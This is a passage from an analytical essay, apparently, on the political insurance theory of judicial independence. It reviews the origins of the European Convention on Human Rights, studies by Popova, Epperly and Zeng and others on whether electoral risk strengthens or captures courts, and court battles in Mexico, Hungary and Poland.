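*The Conservative Human Rights Revolution* (Duranti 2017) argues, by contrast, that conservatives in Britain and France wanted a European court to restrain elected left-wing governments. In 1945 Labour won power in Britain, and socialists and communists together won a majority in France's constituent assembly. The conservatives' allies in the European unity movement included Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition. They held that a democracy in which the majority could do as it liked was little better than a dictatorship.

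The French group consisted mainly of Catholics who had been losing political battles over religious schooling and wanted an international guarantee of parents' rights. Some also hoped that a European court would free or retry Frenchmen convicted of collaborating with the Germans. Teitgen belonged to this Catholic group, although he had fought in the Resistance. The leading British figure was David Maxwell Fyfe, a Conservative member of parliament and former Nuremberg prosecutor. In August 1949 he asked governments to give up "the sovereign right to suppress liberty and democratic institutions", according to the press report *Proposal Before European Council*.

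Maxwell Fyfe was warning about Labour as well as dictators. Duranti's *Curbing Labour's totalitarian temptation* quotes a private memorandum of 1948 in which Maxwell Fyfe wrote that the British executive's legal power was in theory as great as that of Hitler and Mussolini. He objected particularly to wartime controls over industry and labour that the government had kept in peacetime.

Duranti's account resembles Hirschl's theory of declining elites, except that the British Conservatives were already out of office. They wanted to restrain the government of the day as well as its successors, and they tried to do so through the Assembly. When it approved the draft convention on 8 September 1949, the Conservatives present voted in favour, most of the Labour delegates present abstained, and a Labour member cast the only vote against.

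Some Labour ministers shared this view of the convention. At a Cabinet meeting in August 1950 Stafford Cripps, the chancellor of the exchequer, said it would suit only people who believed in a free economy. Moravcsik treats the economic objection as minor, because negotiators dealt with it by narrowing the list of rights. Simpson reports that Cripps blamed an article that Bevin thought had nothing to do with economic planning. Simpson suspects that ministers were really annoyed with Bevin. Their complaints are therefore better evidence of suspicion between the parties than of a threat to Labour's programme.

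The rights in the treaty support both accounts. The convention of 1950 omitted rights to health care and work, as the Conservatives wished, but it protected the right to form trade unions. It also left out the right to property, parents' rights over schooling and a guarantee of free elections, which the Assembly had wanted and a protocol added in 1952. Stephen Sedley, in *Be careful what you wish for* in the London Review of Books, observes that the protocol's clause on schooling went markedly further than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Duranti's conservatives would have wanted to protect property and schooling from an elected left, while Moravcsik's democrats would have wanted to protect free elections from a dictator.

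Both accounts may be right about different people. In a Lawfare review of Duranti's book, the legal scholar Ed Bates distinguishes the people who conceived the convention from the governments that signed it. Simpson also traces the plan for a commission and a court to the European Movement, a private organisation in which Maxwell Fyfe and Teitgen were prominent. Conservatives may have written the plan for their own reasons, and governments may have judged it by how secure their democracies were.

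The accounts still predict different behavior by governments. If fear of dictatorship mattered most, a new democracy would have supported the court whichever party governed it. If fear of the elected left mattered most, support would have depended on the governing party, with conservative governments supporting the court and socialist ones resisting it in old and new democracies alike.

The votes of 1950 do not distinguish well between these predictions. Socialists or social democrats led the governments of Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, all of which opposed binding enforcement, and led none of the seven governments that supported it. The governing party therefore fits the votes almost as well as the age of the democracy does. It also explains the support of Belgium, an old democracy governed by Christian Democrats. But Luxembourg also had a Christian Democratic prime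 minister and did not support binding enforcement, and Greece and Turkey opposed it without having socialist governments. These three cases favour Moravcsik. A new democracy led by a socialist would be a better test, but none took part in the talks.

Britain's later conduct is a better test, because power changed hands while the country remained an old and secure democracy. The Conservatives returned to office in October 1951 and refused to accept either the court or individual petition. A Labour government finally accepted both in 1966. If the Conservatives had still wanted protection from Labour, they should have accepted the court while in power, since Labour could have won any of the next elections. Duranti says they came to think they no longer needed it, an explanation Bates finds too brief. Their refusal suggests they wanted a court to restrain Labour but not their own government.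 It also fits Moravcsik's claim that an old democracy will not accept the loss of sovereignty, whichever party governs.

Fear of an ordinary election defeat may matter more in some other old democracies. *Why Incorporate?* finds that parties' desire for political insurance helped to shape Denmark's and Sweden's decisions in the early 1990s to make the convention part of national law, although both countries were stable democracies.

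France and Italy are the hardest cases to classify because the party conservatives most feared, the Communists, was both left-wing and, in their view, likely to end democracy. A Christian Democrat who wanted protection from a Communist election victory was trying to protect both democracy and conservative policies. Cabinet papers from Paris and Rome could help show whether ministers worried more about one-party rule and political prisoners, which would favour Moravcsik's explanation, or about nationalisation and church schools, which would favour Duranti's.

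## Does the risk of losing office strengthen courts or lead rulers to capture them?

A government can use its own courts to help win its next election, which it can hardly do with a court of foreign judges. Domestic judges decide which candidates may stand, who may hold a rally and whether an opposition party's main donor goes to prison for tax fraud. A government that expects to lose may want these judges on its side now more than it wants fair treatment later. It can capture a court, meaning bring it under government control, by packing it, purging it or changing how judges are chosen, for example. Some political scientists argue that in much of the world fear of defeat makes capture more likely, whereas the insurance theory predicts the opposite.

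### Why weak governments may need obedient judges

Maria Popova sets out this argument in *Judges and Politicians* as a theory of "strategic pressure". It applies to what Popova calls emerging democracies, countries that hold contested elections but where nobody can be sure the rules will last. Popova accepts that competition protects courts in old democracies, where politicians expect elections to continue indefinitely.

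In emerging democracies, many opposition parties depend on one leader, a few rich backers and perhaps one newspaper, so a single ruling that strikes the leader off the ballot or convicts the main backer can ruin the party. An established party has hundreds of donors and branches across the country, so a government would have to win many cases to do the same damage.

A weak government can also pressure judges with little effort or risk. It may lack the votes to pass a law curbing the courts, but it can withhold benefits that judges are due, send the tax authorities to investigate them or have someone telephone them. The press may be too inexperienced or too frightened to report it. When an election is close, the government has reason to interfere in more cases, such as a business dispute involving a company that finances the opposition. More judges then come under pressure, and none can be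 sure that the others will resist.

These politicians have less use for independent courts as insurance against losing office. They do not trust their rivals to show restraint in return, and they may not expect to be in politics for long. Some have other protection, such as compromising material about the people who might prosecute them.

The disagreement depends largely on whether judges can help a ruler stay in office. Epperly and Zeng assume in their model that judges cannot. Suppose again that staying in office is worth 1 and a safe retirement 0.6, and that an independent court halves the risk of punishment but takes 0.06 off the leader's expected value. Suppose also that the leader has an even chance of losing office and, with obedient judges, would then face an 80 per cent risk of punishment. The leader can expect 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6) − 0.06 = 0.62 with the independent court and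 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.56 with obedient judges, and so should want the independent court.

If obedient judges can also reduce the leader's chance of losing from 50 to 40 per cent, the leader can expect 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6), or about 0.65, and should capture the court. A reduction of only seven percentage points would be enough to change the decision. Single rulings seldom change the chance of losing that much in an old democracy, but they might where parties are fragile.

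Popova compares Russian and Ukrainian courts around the parliamentary campaigns of 2002 and 2003. According to Aydın's summary in *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* (2013), Ukraine's elections were more competitive than Russia's, and its politicians had a stronger incentive to interfere in court decisions. Popova attributes the lower independence of Ukraine's courts to this greater competition. The insurance theory predicts the opposite, although other differences between the two countries could explain the result.

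The comparison is also poor evidence that Russian judges restrained their government. Vladimir Putin's government had less need of obedient judges because it could change the law. Popova describes how the government eliminated two liberal parties, Yabloko and the Union of Right Forces, before the 2007 elections by rewriting the rules on party registration. A secure government may leave judges alone because it can get what it wants without them, and judges left alone for that reason are of little use to the opposition.

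Popova's argument mainly concerns trial judges and ordinary cases. A close contest that makes trial judges more obedient to a weak government may make the highest judges less so. In a study of Argentina's Supreme Court, Gretchen Helmke found that justices who expected a government to fall began to rule against it so that its successors would not punish them. In 2004, Ukraine's Supreme Court sided with the opposition despite heavy government pressure and annulled the official result of the presidential run-off. A trial judge who ruled against the government alone would have more to fear from it than from its successor.

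### Presidents who may not finish their terms

Many Latin American presidents have had more to fear from congress and street protests than from elections. Helmke, Jeong and Kim (2022) argue in *Insecure Institutions* that such presidents attack courts because judges can influence whether their opponents in the legislature succeed in removing them. They studied judicial crises, in which politicians manipulate the courts, in 18 Latin American countries after the region's return to democracy.

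In Ecuador, for example, opposition deputies accused President Lucio Gutiérrez of corruption and tried unsuccessfully to impeach him in 2004. According to Aydın, Gutiérrez then claimed that the Supreme Court was loyal to his opponents, and he and his allies in Congress replaced 27 of its 31 judges. He did this to protect himself, but it helped bring him down. The new judges dropped corruption charges against two former presidents, riots broke out, and Congress removed Gutiérrez in 2005.

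The statistical analysis covers 454 observations. In one version, each past presidential crisis in a country raises the estimated probability of an attack on the courts by 3.3 percentage points. Each step up in protest raises it by 1.4 points, and each step up in the president's formal powers by 1 point. Helmke and colleagues treat all three as signs that a president may be removed between elections. The measure of formal powers is the hardest to interpret, because a powerful president may simply find it easier to attack a court.

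The result for protest is less secure than the result for past crises. It loses statistical significance when the full model allows for lasting differences between countries. Protest may also be a response to the attack on the courts. Among 15 listed administrations that had both protests and judicial crises, the protests against Gutiérrez and some of those against Alberto Fujimori in Peru were about the judicial crisis itself.

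To deal with this problem, Helmke and colleagues use world commodity prices as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the supposed cause but has no other connection with the outcome. A fall in the world price of copper can lead to protests in a country that exports it, but an attack on that country's judges cannot have caused the fall. If attacks on judges become more common when price changes have led to protests, the protests are more likely to be the cause.

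Commodity prices predict protest only weakly, however. The squared ratio of their estimated effect to its standard error is about 7, and statisticians usually want at least 10 for an instrument. Falling prices also leave a president with less money to buy support in congress, which could lead to an attack on the courts even without protests. The study gives good evidence that insecure presidents attack courts more often, but weaker evidence that protest causes the attacks.

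Presidents who fear removal do not always attack courts. Indonesia created its constitutional court partly to protect its president, after the assembly had removed her predecessor. Indonesia and Ecuador may have differed because of the judges' expected loyalties. Ecuador's President Gutiérrez faced sitting judges whom he considered enemies, while Indonesia's president and her allies could help choose the members of a new court.

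### Which governments create strong courts

Studies of how courts begin give the insurance theory more support. Ginsburg tested it on 18 constitutional courts in post-communist countries, using the number of judges, the length of their terms, and whether citizens or ordinary courts could bring cases. The theory predicts weaker courts where the largest party has a bigger lead in seats.

All three relationships have the predicted direction, but only the one for the number of judges is significant on its own. Its coefficient in Ginsburg's country data is about −10.2, so a lead larger by 10 percentage points goes with about one fewer judge. Its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) is −2.30, and in a sample this small, values beyond about ±2.1 are significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The t-statistics for term length and access are −1.22 and −1.03, so chance could easily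 explain either result. An index combining all three features is significant, with a t-statistic of −2.47.

The index is therefore less persuasive than it appears, because much of its significance comes from the number of judges. Ginsburg treats a larger court as a better one, but governments also enlarge courts to pack them.

The results are also sensitive to single countries. Leaving out Armenia, which had both a dominant party and judges appointed for life, doubles the estimated effect on term length in Ginsburg's data and makes it statistically significant, with a t-statistic of about −2.6. A narrow lead in seats also does not always mean weak control. In Belarus, the largest party led by only 3 percentage points, but President Alexander Lukashenko was soon ruling as a dictator.

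A much larger study reaches a similar conclusion about the decision to adopt judicial review. Ginsburg and Versteeg (2014), in *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, assembled data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. Their model allows for each country's lasting characteristics and for the possibility that countries copy one another. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives adoption. They found no general evidence that federalism, new ideas or the spread of international norms does so, as they report in *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*

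Outside influences may still affect which kind of court a country chooses. Between 1947 and 2019, countries with a civil-law tradition were more likely than common-law countries to create a separate constitutional court. So were countries that worked with the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutions.

Adopting judicial review does not make judges independent. Ginsburg and Versteeg report in *Models of Constitutional Review* that nearly three-quarters of constitutions provide for it, including those of many non-democracies. A dictator can sign such a constitution and then appoint friends to the court.

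A reform can strengthen a court and also help rulers capture it. In *The paradox of judicial reforms in Latin America*, Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán examined the careers of about 4,000 justices who served between 1900 and 2021. They found that reforms giving courts more power also tended to produce vacancies, because sitting judges resigned or the court grew. The reforming parties could then appoint loyal judges.

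Advocates of the insurance theory regard Mexico's 1994 judicial reform as a standard case. The Institutional Revolutionary Party had governed for 65 years and was losing its hold on the country when it gave the Supreme Court new powers to review laws. But the reform also replaced the existing justices with a new, smaller bench. Researchers who recorded only the court's new powers would miss the government's chance to choose the judges who would use them.

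### Competition and independence in practice

Other studies measure how independent judges are in practice. Stephenson modeled why winning parties might obey a court when parties take turns in power, and tested the model on 159 countries. According to Aydın, he found support for the prediction that independent courts last only where politics is competitive. Epperly and Zeng object that this comparison mixes democracies with autocracies, where rulers may learn little from an election about their risk of losing power.

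Aydın examined whether political competition affects judicial independence in the same way in every democracy, using averages for 97 countries from 2000 to 2008. The study takes its judicial independence scores, from 0 to 10, from a World Economic Forum survey. It measures competition by the gap in seats between the two largest parties, with a smaller gap meaning more competition. Its democracy scores, from 0 to 1, use civil liberties ratings but leave out the parts that directly reflect elections or the courts.

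With controls for income, legal tradition and other factors, the estimated effect of moving from the least to the most competitive politics is

−5.15 + (8.84 × level of democracy)

This is a fall of about 3.4 points in judicial independence for a country with a democracy score of 0.2, and a rise of about 2.8 points for a country scoring 0.9. Popova's theory predicts the fall, and the insurance theory predicts the rise.

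Neither theory gets much support from countries with middling democracy scores. The negative effect is significant only below a score of about 0.3, and the positive effect only above about 0.8. At the average score of 0.72, the estimated effect is a small rise that could be due to chance.

The negative result also depends on counting some doubtful cases as democracies. Cameroon, where Paul Biya has been president since 1982, is in the sample with a score of 0. Epperly argues in *(Re)examining the insurance model of judicial independence across democracies* that the definition of democracy matters especially in tests of this kind. Excluding countries where the opposition has no realistic chance of winning might leave too few cases to show that competition harms courts.

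Aydın could not rule out reverse causation either. Independent judges may keep elections fair, and fair elections are often closer. This could produce the positive result in advanced democracies even if no politician there thought of courts as insurance. It would not produce the negative result in new democracies, but a divided parliament there may be a sign of weak parties and weak institutions generally, including courts.

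Davis (2024), in *The “Case” for Independent Courts*, found that autocracies between 1960 and 2010 tended to have more independent courts when the regime was at greater risk of breaking down. One might expect the reverse if competition harms courts in weak democracies. Davis estimated the risk of breakdown in a given year from the leader's age, the level of civil unrest and whether the economy was in crisis, then compared it with judicial independence in 2,212 country-years (one country in one year). Each one-unit rise in estimated risk was associated with a rise of 0.015 in independence, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.006.

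The effect is statistically significant but small. By comparison, independence was 0.026 lower in personalist regimes, where one leader faces few constraints from colleagues, than in the study's reference group of other autocracies. The measure of risk is indirect, since an ageing dictator may expect to die in office and have little fear of prosecution. Because the study does not control for a separate baseline in each country, lasting differences between countries could also account for the result.

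It is also unclear how much a court could protect a fallen dictator. Davis notes that most autocrats who lose power do so through coups or uprisings, and Epperly and Zeng think the law offers little protection against extralegal attacks. A junta need not bring its predecessor before a judge. Randazzo, Gibler and Reid, in *Examining the Development of Judicial Independence*, agree with earlier research that the insurance theory does not adequately explain judicial independence until a country democratises.

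### Adding the severity of defeat

Epperly and Zeng provide the most thorough test among democracies, using more than 2,200 country-years of data from 85 countries between 1960 and 2006. Their main model gives each country its own baseline, so it mostly compares a country's courts in one period with the same courts in another. This suits a theory about how politicians react when their prospects change.

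They measure the demand for insurance as

competition × (1 + share of past leaders punished)

Competition runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the opposition's share of legislative seats and its unity. The second term is 1 plus the share of the country's leaders since the Second World War who were imprisoned, exiled or killed as punishment after leaving office. In 1970 this share was over 60 per cent in Venezuela, 12.5 per cent in Costa Rica and zero in India. If competition is 0.4, demand is 0.4 in a country that has punished no former leader and 0.8 in one that has punished them all. Adding 1 means that a leader whose predecessors all retired safely still has some reason to want a court.

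Courts were more independent when demand was higher. The relationship remained highly significant after Epperly and Zeng controlled for national income and the age of the democracy. It also held when they gave competition more weight, and when they set demand to zero where the opposition was too weak to be a serious threat.

Causation could still run the other way, because independent judges make it harder to punish former leaders. A country whose courts have long been independent will probably have punished few of them and so appear to have little demand for insurance. Epperly and Zeng therefore looked for instrumental variables that would affect the demand for insurance but have no other influence on courts.

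They used oil production and foreign aid as predictors of the chance of losing office, because a government with oil or aid money can spend more without raising taxes, which makes it less likely to lose. They used the share of former leaders punished in neighbouring countries as a predictor of the danger after losing, because a president who sees a former leader imprisoned in a neighbouring country may fear the same fate. One instrument is oil production multiplied by 1 plus the neighbours' share, and the other uses aid in place of oil. They first predicted demand from these instruments, then tested whether courts were more independent where predicted demand was higher.

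With both instruments, the estimated effect is 0.44 (standard error 0.17). Epperly and Zeng calculate that a rise in demand from 0.37 to 0.57, which takes a country from the lowest quarter of observations to the edge of the highest, increases independence by one standard deviation. They compare this increase to the change in Botswana's courts between the late 1970s and the mid-2000s.

The Sargan test checks whether the two instruments, oil and aid, give similar estimates of the effect, as they should if both affect courts only through the demand for insurance. The p-value is 0.08, meaning that valid instruments would give estimates at least this different about 8 per cent of the time. This is above the usual 5 per cent threshold for rejecting them. Epperly and Zeng take the result as evidence that the instruments are valid, but a difference too small to reject them does not prove this. The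 test also cannot detect an error that affects both instruments equally, which is a risk here because both contain the same figure for neighbouring countries.

There are good reasons to doubt each part. A government with oil money depends less on private investors, so it may have less reason to protect property through independent courts. Aid donors often pay for judicial reform or require it in return. Neighbouring countries often share a legal tradition and a history of coups, which can affect their courts directly.

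Multiplying oil by punishment in neighboring countries creates another difficulty, because more oil should lower the demand for insurance while more punishment should raise it. A high value of the instrument could therefore mean either that a leader is safe or that a leader has much to fear. The instrument predicts demand statistically, but it is hard to tell which leaders' fears it reflects.

The large gap between the estimates is another reason for caution. In the version that gives competition more weight, the estimated effect is 0.03 without instruments and 0.44 with them. Errors in measuring demand could make the first figure too low, but if oil, aid or neighbours also affect courts in other ways, the second could be much too high.

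Even if demand as a whole matters, the study does not establish that the severity of defeat does. In 57 per cent of country-years, the share of leaders punished was zero, so the measure of demand reflected only competition. When Epperly and Zeng entered competition and punishment as separate variables, with instruments for both, each was associated with lower judicial independence. They reject this version because it fails the Sargan test and because their theory concerns the two in combination. Both reasons are fair, but the support for their theory depends on a particular way of combining the two measures.

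A government that faces a strong opposition in the legislature is more likely to lose the next election, and it also finds it harder to pass a law against the courts. Boston and colleagues attribute judicial independence to this difficulty in passing laws, however likely a change of government is. Epperly and Zeng's measure of competition rises with both the risk of losing office and the difficulty of passing laws, so their result is consistent with either explanation.

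### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from the studies' different measures of risk and of the courts.

| Cases | Measure of risk | Measure of courts | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 post-communist countries | Largest party's lead in seats | Written rules on size, terms and access | Less dominant parties, stronger courts on paper |
| 204 countries, 1781–2011 | Electoral politics | Adoption of judicial review | Electoral politics drives adoption |
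| 97 democracies, 2000–2008 | Gap in seats between the two largest parties | Survey rating of actual independence | More competition, more independence in advanced democracies and less in the weakest |
| 85 democracies, 1960–2006 | Opposition strength and past punishment of leaders | Index of actual independence | More demand for insurance, more independence |
| Autocracies, 1960–2010 | Leader's age, unrest and economic crisis | Index of actual independence | More risk, slightly more independence |
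| 18 Latin American countries | Past presidential crises, formal powers and protest | Attacks on courts | More risk, more attacks |

Uncertainty about who will hold office can produce a strong court and later an attack on it, because creating a court and leaving it alone are different decisions. Drafters who do not know who will win can agree on neutral judges before anyone has an election at stake. A government already in office knows which judges it faces and what it needs from them.

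Formal and actual independence can also move in opposite directions. Aydın found that constitutional protections for judges had no significant relationship with their independence in practice. Popova suggests that a weak government may pass reforms to appear committed to the rule of law while still pressuring judges in private. Such a government would appear to support the courts in studies of written rules but to oppose them in studies of actual rulings.

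The effect on courts also depends on how a leader might lose office. An election gives a party time to prepare for opposition and some hope of returning to power. A president whom congress may remove next month has little use for protection several years away, but a friendly ruling now could save the presidency. Helmke and colleagues' finding about removal between elections is therefore compatible with Epperly and Zeng's about elections.

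The severity of losing office is harder to account for, because a leader who might face prison wants both a fair trial and a way to avoid losing. Epperly and Zeng expect their theory's prediction to reverse where politicians see their rivals as an existential threat and believe that the court has taken a side. Those politicians no longer see judges who are independent of the government as protection.

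Some governments may also oppose courts for ideological reasons. Between 1975 and 2014, high courts tended to be less independent in democracies governed by populists, meaning politicians hostile to elites and to political pluralism. The risk of losing office may not restrain such politicians. For example, Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2007 and knew it could lose again, but it still took control of the Constitutional Tribunal after winning a majority in 2015. It lost that majority in 2023.

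The evidence that rulers strengthen courts as insurance against losing office is strongest where rivals negotiate a new constitution, and reasonably good where elections have long been secure. The case that the risk of losing office leads rulers to capture courts is strongest where judges can help decide who governs and the government can easily influence them. For most countries in between, these studies do not show which effect is larger.

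### Evidence that could settle the question

A better test would begin with an event that suddenly changes a government's prospects but has nothing to do with its courts, such as the unexpected death of a popular party leader. Researchers could then track how the government treated judges over the next few months, including any informal pressure. They would need to compare different types of case, because the insurance theory predicts more restraint in all of them, while Popova's theory predicts more interference, mainly in cases about elections, the press and opposition money.

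Presidents who cannot run again offer another test of whether rulers strengthen courts as insurance for when they leave office. A friendly court can do less to keep these presidents in power, but they may still fear prosecution. If insurance matters, they should treat courts better when their predecessors have gone to prison. Researchers would have to separate presidents who accept the term limit from those who want judges to remove it, and account for those who use courts to help a chosen successor.

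Studies within one country could hold national laws constant. Epperly and Zeng cite research on Argentina in which the concentration of political power in a province helps explain how independent its judges are. Following such provinces through changes of government would show whether courts gained independence before a dominant party lost, as the insurance theory implies, or only after its opponents had enough seats to block an attack on the courts.

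Judges may begin ruling against a failing government because it has stopped interfering or because they want to protect themselves from its successors. Where courts assign cases by lot, researchers could help separate these explanations by comparing judges about to retire with judges who expect to serve under the next government. If only those who expect to stay begin ruling against the government, they are probably protecting themselves. If both groups do, the government has more likely stopped interfering.

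## Do courts protect the parties that created them once they lose?

The insurance theory assumes that an independent court helps leaders after they lose office. Epperly (2013), in *The Provision of Insurance?*, noted that few researchers had tested this assumption and examined what happened to leaders who left power between 1960 and 2004. Former leaders were significantly more likely to escape punishment where courts were more independent.

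Studies of this question use records that classify former rulers by the worst thing that happened to them within a year of leaving office: nothing, exile, prison or death. Between 1960 and 2000, about a quarter suffered exile, prison or death. For 1,077 departures in those years, the records are matched with a score from 0 to 1 for how independent the country's courts were in practice. In a country with average income and an average level of democracy, a leader's estimated chance of going unpunished is about 77 per cent with the least independent courts and at least 97 per cent with the most independent. Few countries ever move from one extreme to the other, but by the same estimate, a rise of 0.2 in the score would increase a leader's chance of going unpunished from 75 per cent to about 83 per cent.

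Safe countries may simply have both independent judges and forgiving politicians. More than 40 per cent of former autocrats were punished, compared with about 5 per cent of former leaders of countries that stayed democratic. Controlling for democracy and national income cuts the estimated effect of courts by more than half. The remaining effect is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the control for democracy is a yes or no measure, so it treats Sweden the same as a democracy on the edge of a coup. A coup could also create the pattern by itself, since soldiers who jail a president may also purge the judges.

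The type of punishment gives another reason for caution. Where courts are independent, leaders are exiled much less often and imprisoned somewhat less often, but there is no clear difference in killings, of which there were only about 50. The difference in imprisonment disappears when the analysis also accounts for inflation and economic growth, even though imprisonment is the punishment judges control most directly. Independent courts may still prevent exile, if leaders flee because they expect obedient judges to convict them. But exile is also common after coups, and the data cannot show which explanation is right.

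A one-year window misses slower reprisals. South Korea's Roh Tae-woo left office in 1993 and went to prison in 1995, so he would count as unpunished. The records also put fair convictions and show trials in the same category, although an independent court should prevent only show trials.

The statistics make it plausible that courts protect former leaders, but the data cover only personal safety. A party also wants to preserve its policies and its chance of winning again. Following particular courts through changes of power makes it easier to see whether they protect those interests.

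### Mexico's court after the PRI

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) began losing state and local elections before it lost national ones. In 2005 the political scientist Jodi Finkel argued that President Ernesto Zedillo strengthened the Supreme Court in 1994 because these losses had left the party unsure of keeping the presidency, and it wanted protection in case it lost. Finkel expected such reforms to be more likely to produce a powerful court when the ruling party was less likely to be re-elected.

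The reform let a third of the members of either chamber of Congress challenge a new law, which is what a future opposition would want. But eight of the eleven justices had to agree to strike a law down. That suited a party still in government, because four friendly justices were enough to save any law.

The PRI lost the presidency in 2000 to Vicente Fox of the National Action Party (PAN) but remained the largest party in Congress. In 2002 the court sided with Congress and annulled Fox's decree giving private firms a larger role in generating electricity. In 2005 it sided with Fox and held that a president could veto the budget. The same year it ruled that the time limit had not expired in the case of Luis Echeverría, a former PRI president, which let a prosecutor pursue him over the killing of student protesters in 1971. A lower-court judge rejected the charge that July.

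The PRI won some cases, lost others and returned to the presidency in 2012, which is roughly what one would expect from neutral insurance. It is unclear how much the judges protected the party, because its seats in Congress and its control of most state governments also protected it.

The PRI's next defeat, in 2018, was much worse. Andrés Manuel López Obrador won, and his party, Morena, soon dominated Congress. In 2023 the court struck down changes to election law that would have sharply cut the staff of the body that runs elections. The ruling helped every opposition party, including the PRI. In February 2024 López Obrador proposed that voters elect all the country's judges.

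In June 2024, Mexico's governing party, Morena, and its allies won about 54 per cent of the vote for the lower house and 364 of its 500 seats, more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. They were one seat short in the Senate until a senator from the opposition PAN changed sides, and the amendment passed in September. It ended the terms of all the sitting Supreme Court justices and reduced the court to nine members. About 13 per cent of voters took part in the first judicial elections in June 2025, which filled the Supreme Court and about half of the other federal judgeships. López Obrador had nominated all three of the sitting justices who won seats on the new court.

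The PRI, by then down to fewer than 40 deputies, was among the parties that challenged the amendment in court. In November 2024 seven of the eleven justices were ready to strike down parts of it. The challenge failed partly because striking them down required eight votes, under a rule the PRI had adopted in 1994 to protect its own laws.

No one knows yet whether the new court will work as insurance for Morena, because the party has not lost power. The justices' terms run beyond the next presidential election, in 2030, so they could protect the party if it lost then. But Morena had just won by a landslide when it created the court, so it had little reason to think about defeat. The timing suggests that it mainly wanted to remove judges who were obstructing it.

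### Hungary's court and the two-thirds majority

Hungary's communists helped create the constitutional court in 1989, a few months before they badly lost free elections. In 1991 the new centre-right majority passed a law reopening murder and treason cases that the communist regime had declined to prosecute for political reasons. The court struck the law down in March 1992, ruling that the state could not revive a case once the time limit had expired. This protected people from the former regime against prosecution under the law. South Korea's judges later let similar prosecutions go ahead.

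The Socialists, the communists' successors, won the 1994 election, and a year later the same judges struck down parts of their austerity programme. According to Versteeg, the court overturned roughly a third of the legislation it reviewed in the years after 1990. The Socialists and their liberal partners held 72 per cent of the seats and could have rewritten the constitution to stop the court, but they left it alone. The Socialists had been in opposition only a year before, and they hoped to join the European Union, which expected its members to have independent courts. They also needed the votes of the liberals, who valued the court.

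In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats in Hungary's parliament, and used its majority to weaken the Constitutional Court. It changed the nomination rules so that it could choose judges without the opposition. When the court struck down a retroactive tax, parliament took away most of the court's power to review budgets and taxes. Fidesz then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, which gave it more seats to fill, and in 2013 annulled the rulings made under the old constitution. It could do all this legally because parliament could amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote.

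Dixon and Ginsburg identify this as a limit of constitutional insurance, which fails when one party gains enough votes to rewrite the rules. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a court left a party 4 units worse off if it won and 15 units better off if it lost to vengeful rivals, so the party wanted a court if its chance of losing was above 21 per cent. If half of all defeats are landslides after which the court is useless, the average benefit after a defeat falls to 7.5 units, and the party wants a court only if its chance of losing is above 35 per cent.

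Electoral rules affect how often such landslides happen. In both Hungary and Mexico, a little over half the vote was enough to meet a two-thirds requirement. Drafters who want lasting insurance therefore need to consider how votes become seats as well as how judges are chosen, because the same clause protects them better under proportional representation.

The captured court also actively helped Fidesz's later governments. After losing its two-thirds majority in by-elections, the party tried in 2016 to amend the constitution so that Hungary could resist EU plans to relocate migrants, but fell two votes short. Within weeks the court found that the constitution already let it protect Hungary's "constitutional identity" against EU measures, which gave Orbán much of what the amendment would have.

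The captured court's judges had twelve-year terms and could have obstructed a government with an ordinary majority for a long time. But in April 2026 Fidesz lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won more than two-thirds of the seats with a little over half the vote and could therefore amend the constitution without Fidesz. The court could have helped protect Fidesz after a narrow defeat, but the electoral system Fidesz had kept made a large defeat more likely.

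A two-thirds majority can repair a court or capture it again, and the first steps look much the same. Replacing Fidesz's judges by amendment would restore fair hearings for Fidesz's opponents, but it would also confirm that each new two-thirds majority may choose its own court. The losing side would be safer if Magyar gave the opposition a real say in choosing the replacements.

### Poland's five judges

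Civic Platform had governed Poland since 2007 and expected to lose the election of 25 October 2015. On 8 October its majority in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elected five judges to the fifteen-member Constitutional Tribunal. Three of the seats fell vacant in early November, while the outgoing Sejm was still in office. The other two fell vacant in December, so the next Sejm should have filled them. If all five judges had taken their seats, parliaments led by Civic Platform would have chosen 14 of the 15.

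Law and Justice won the election with about 38 per cent of the vote and 235 of the 460 seats. President Andrzej Duda, its ally, refused to swear in any of the five judges the outgoing Sejm had elected, and in December the new Sejm elected five of its own. The Tribunal ruled the next day that the outgoing Sejm had validly elected three of its judges but not the other two. Duda still did not swear in the three. The government also refused to publish some of the Tribunal's rulings, which under Polish law kept them from taking effect. A year later the Tribunal's president retired, and the successor Duda appointed let the three judges elected by the new Sejm to the already filled seats hear cases.

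Law and Justice never had the votes to amend the constitution, but it captured the Tribunal with ordinary statutes, a friendly president and a refusal to publish judgments. A party can therefore defeat a court with far fewer votes than a constitutional amendment requires. Versteeg explains that the judges could do so little because a ruling against an attack on a court has force only if the attackers comply.

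Civic Platform's two extra judges are a good example of Dixon and Ginsburg's other limit, that partisan overreach invites retaliation, but they were probably not the main cause of Law and Justice's response. If Law and Justice had objected only to those two, it could have replaced them and sworn in the other three, whose election the Tribunal had upheld. Its leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, had already said in 2011 that there would one day be "Budapest in Warsaw".

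The extra judges made the attack on the Tribunal easier to justify, because Civic Platform had given its rivals a fair complaint. If it had appointed three judges instead of five, it would still have chosen most of the Tribunal, so it took a considerable risk for very little extra protection.

### What the captured Tribunal did for Law and Justice

Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, and its Constitutional Tribunal then began to act as insurance. Donald Tusk's new coalition wanted to put Adam Glapiński, the central bank governor and a long-standing associate of Kaczyński, before a special court for senior officials. The law required an absolute majority of the Sejm, which the coalition had with 248 seats. In January 2024 the Tribunal ruled that the threshold should be three-fifths, or 276 votes. In September it ruled that a parliamentary inquiry into the previous government's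 use of Pegasus spyware was unconstitutional.

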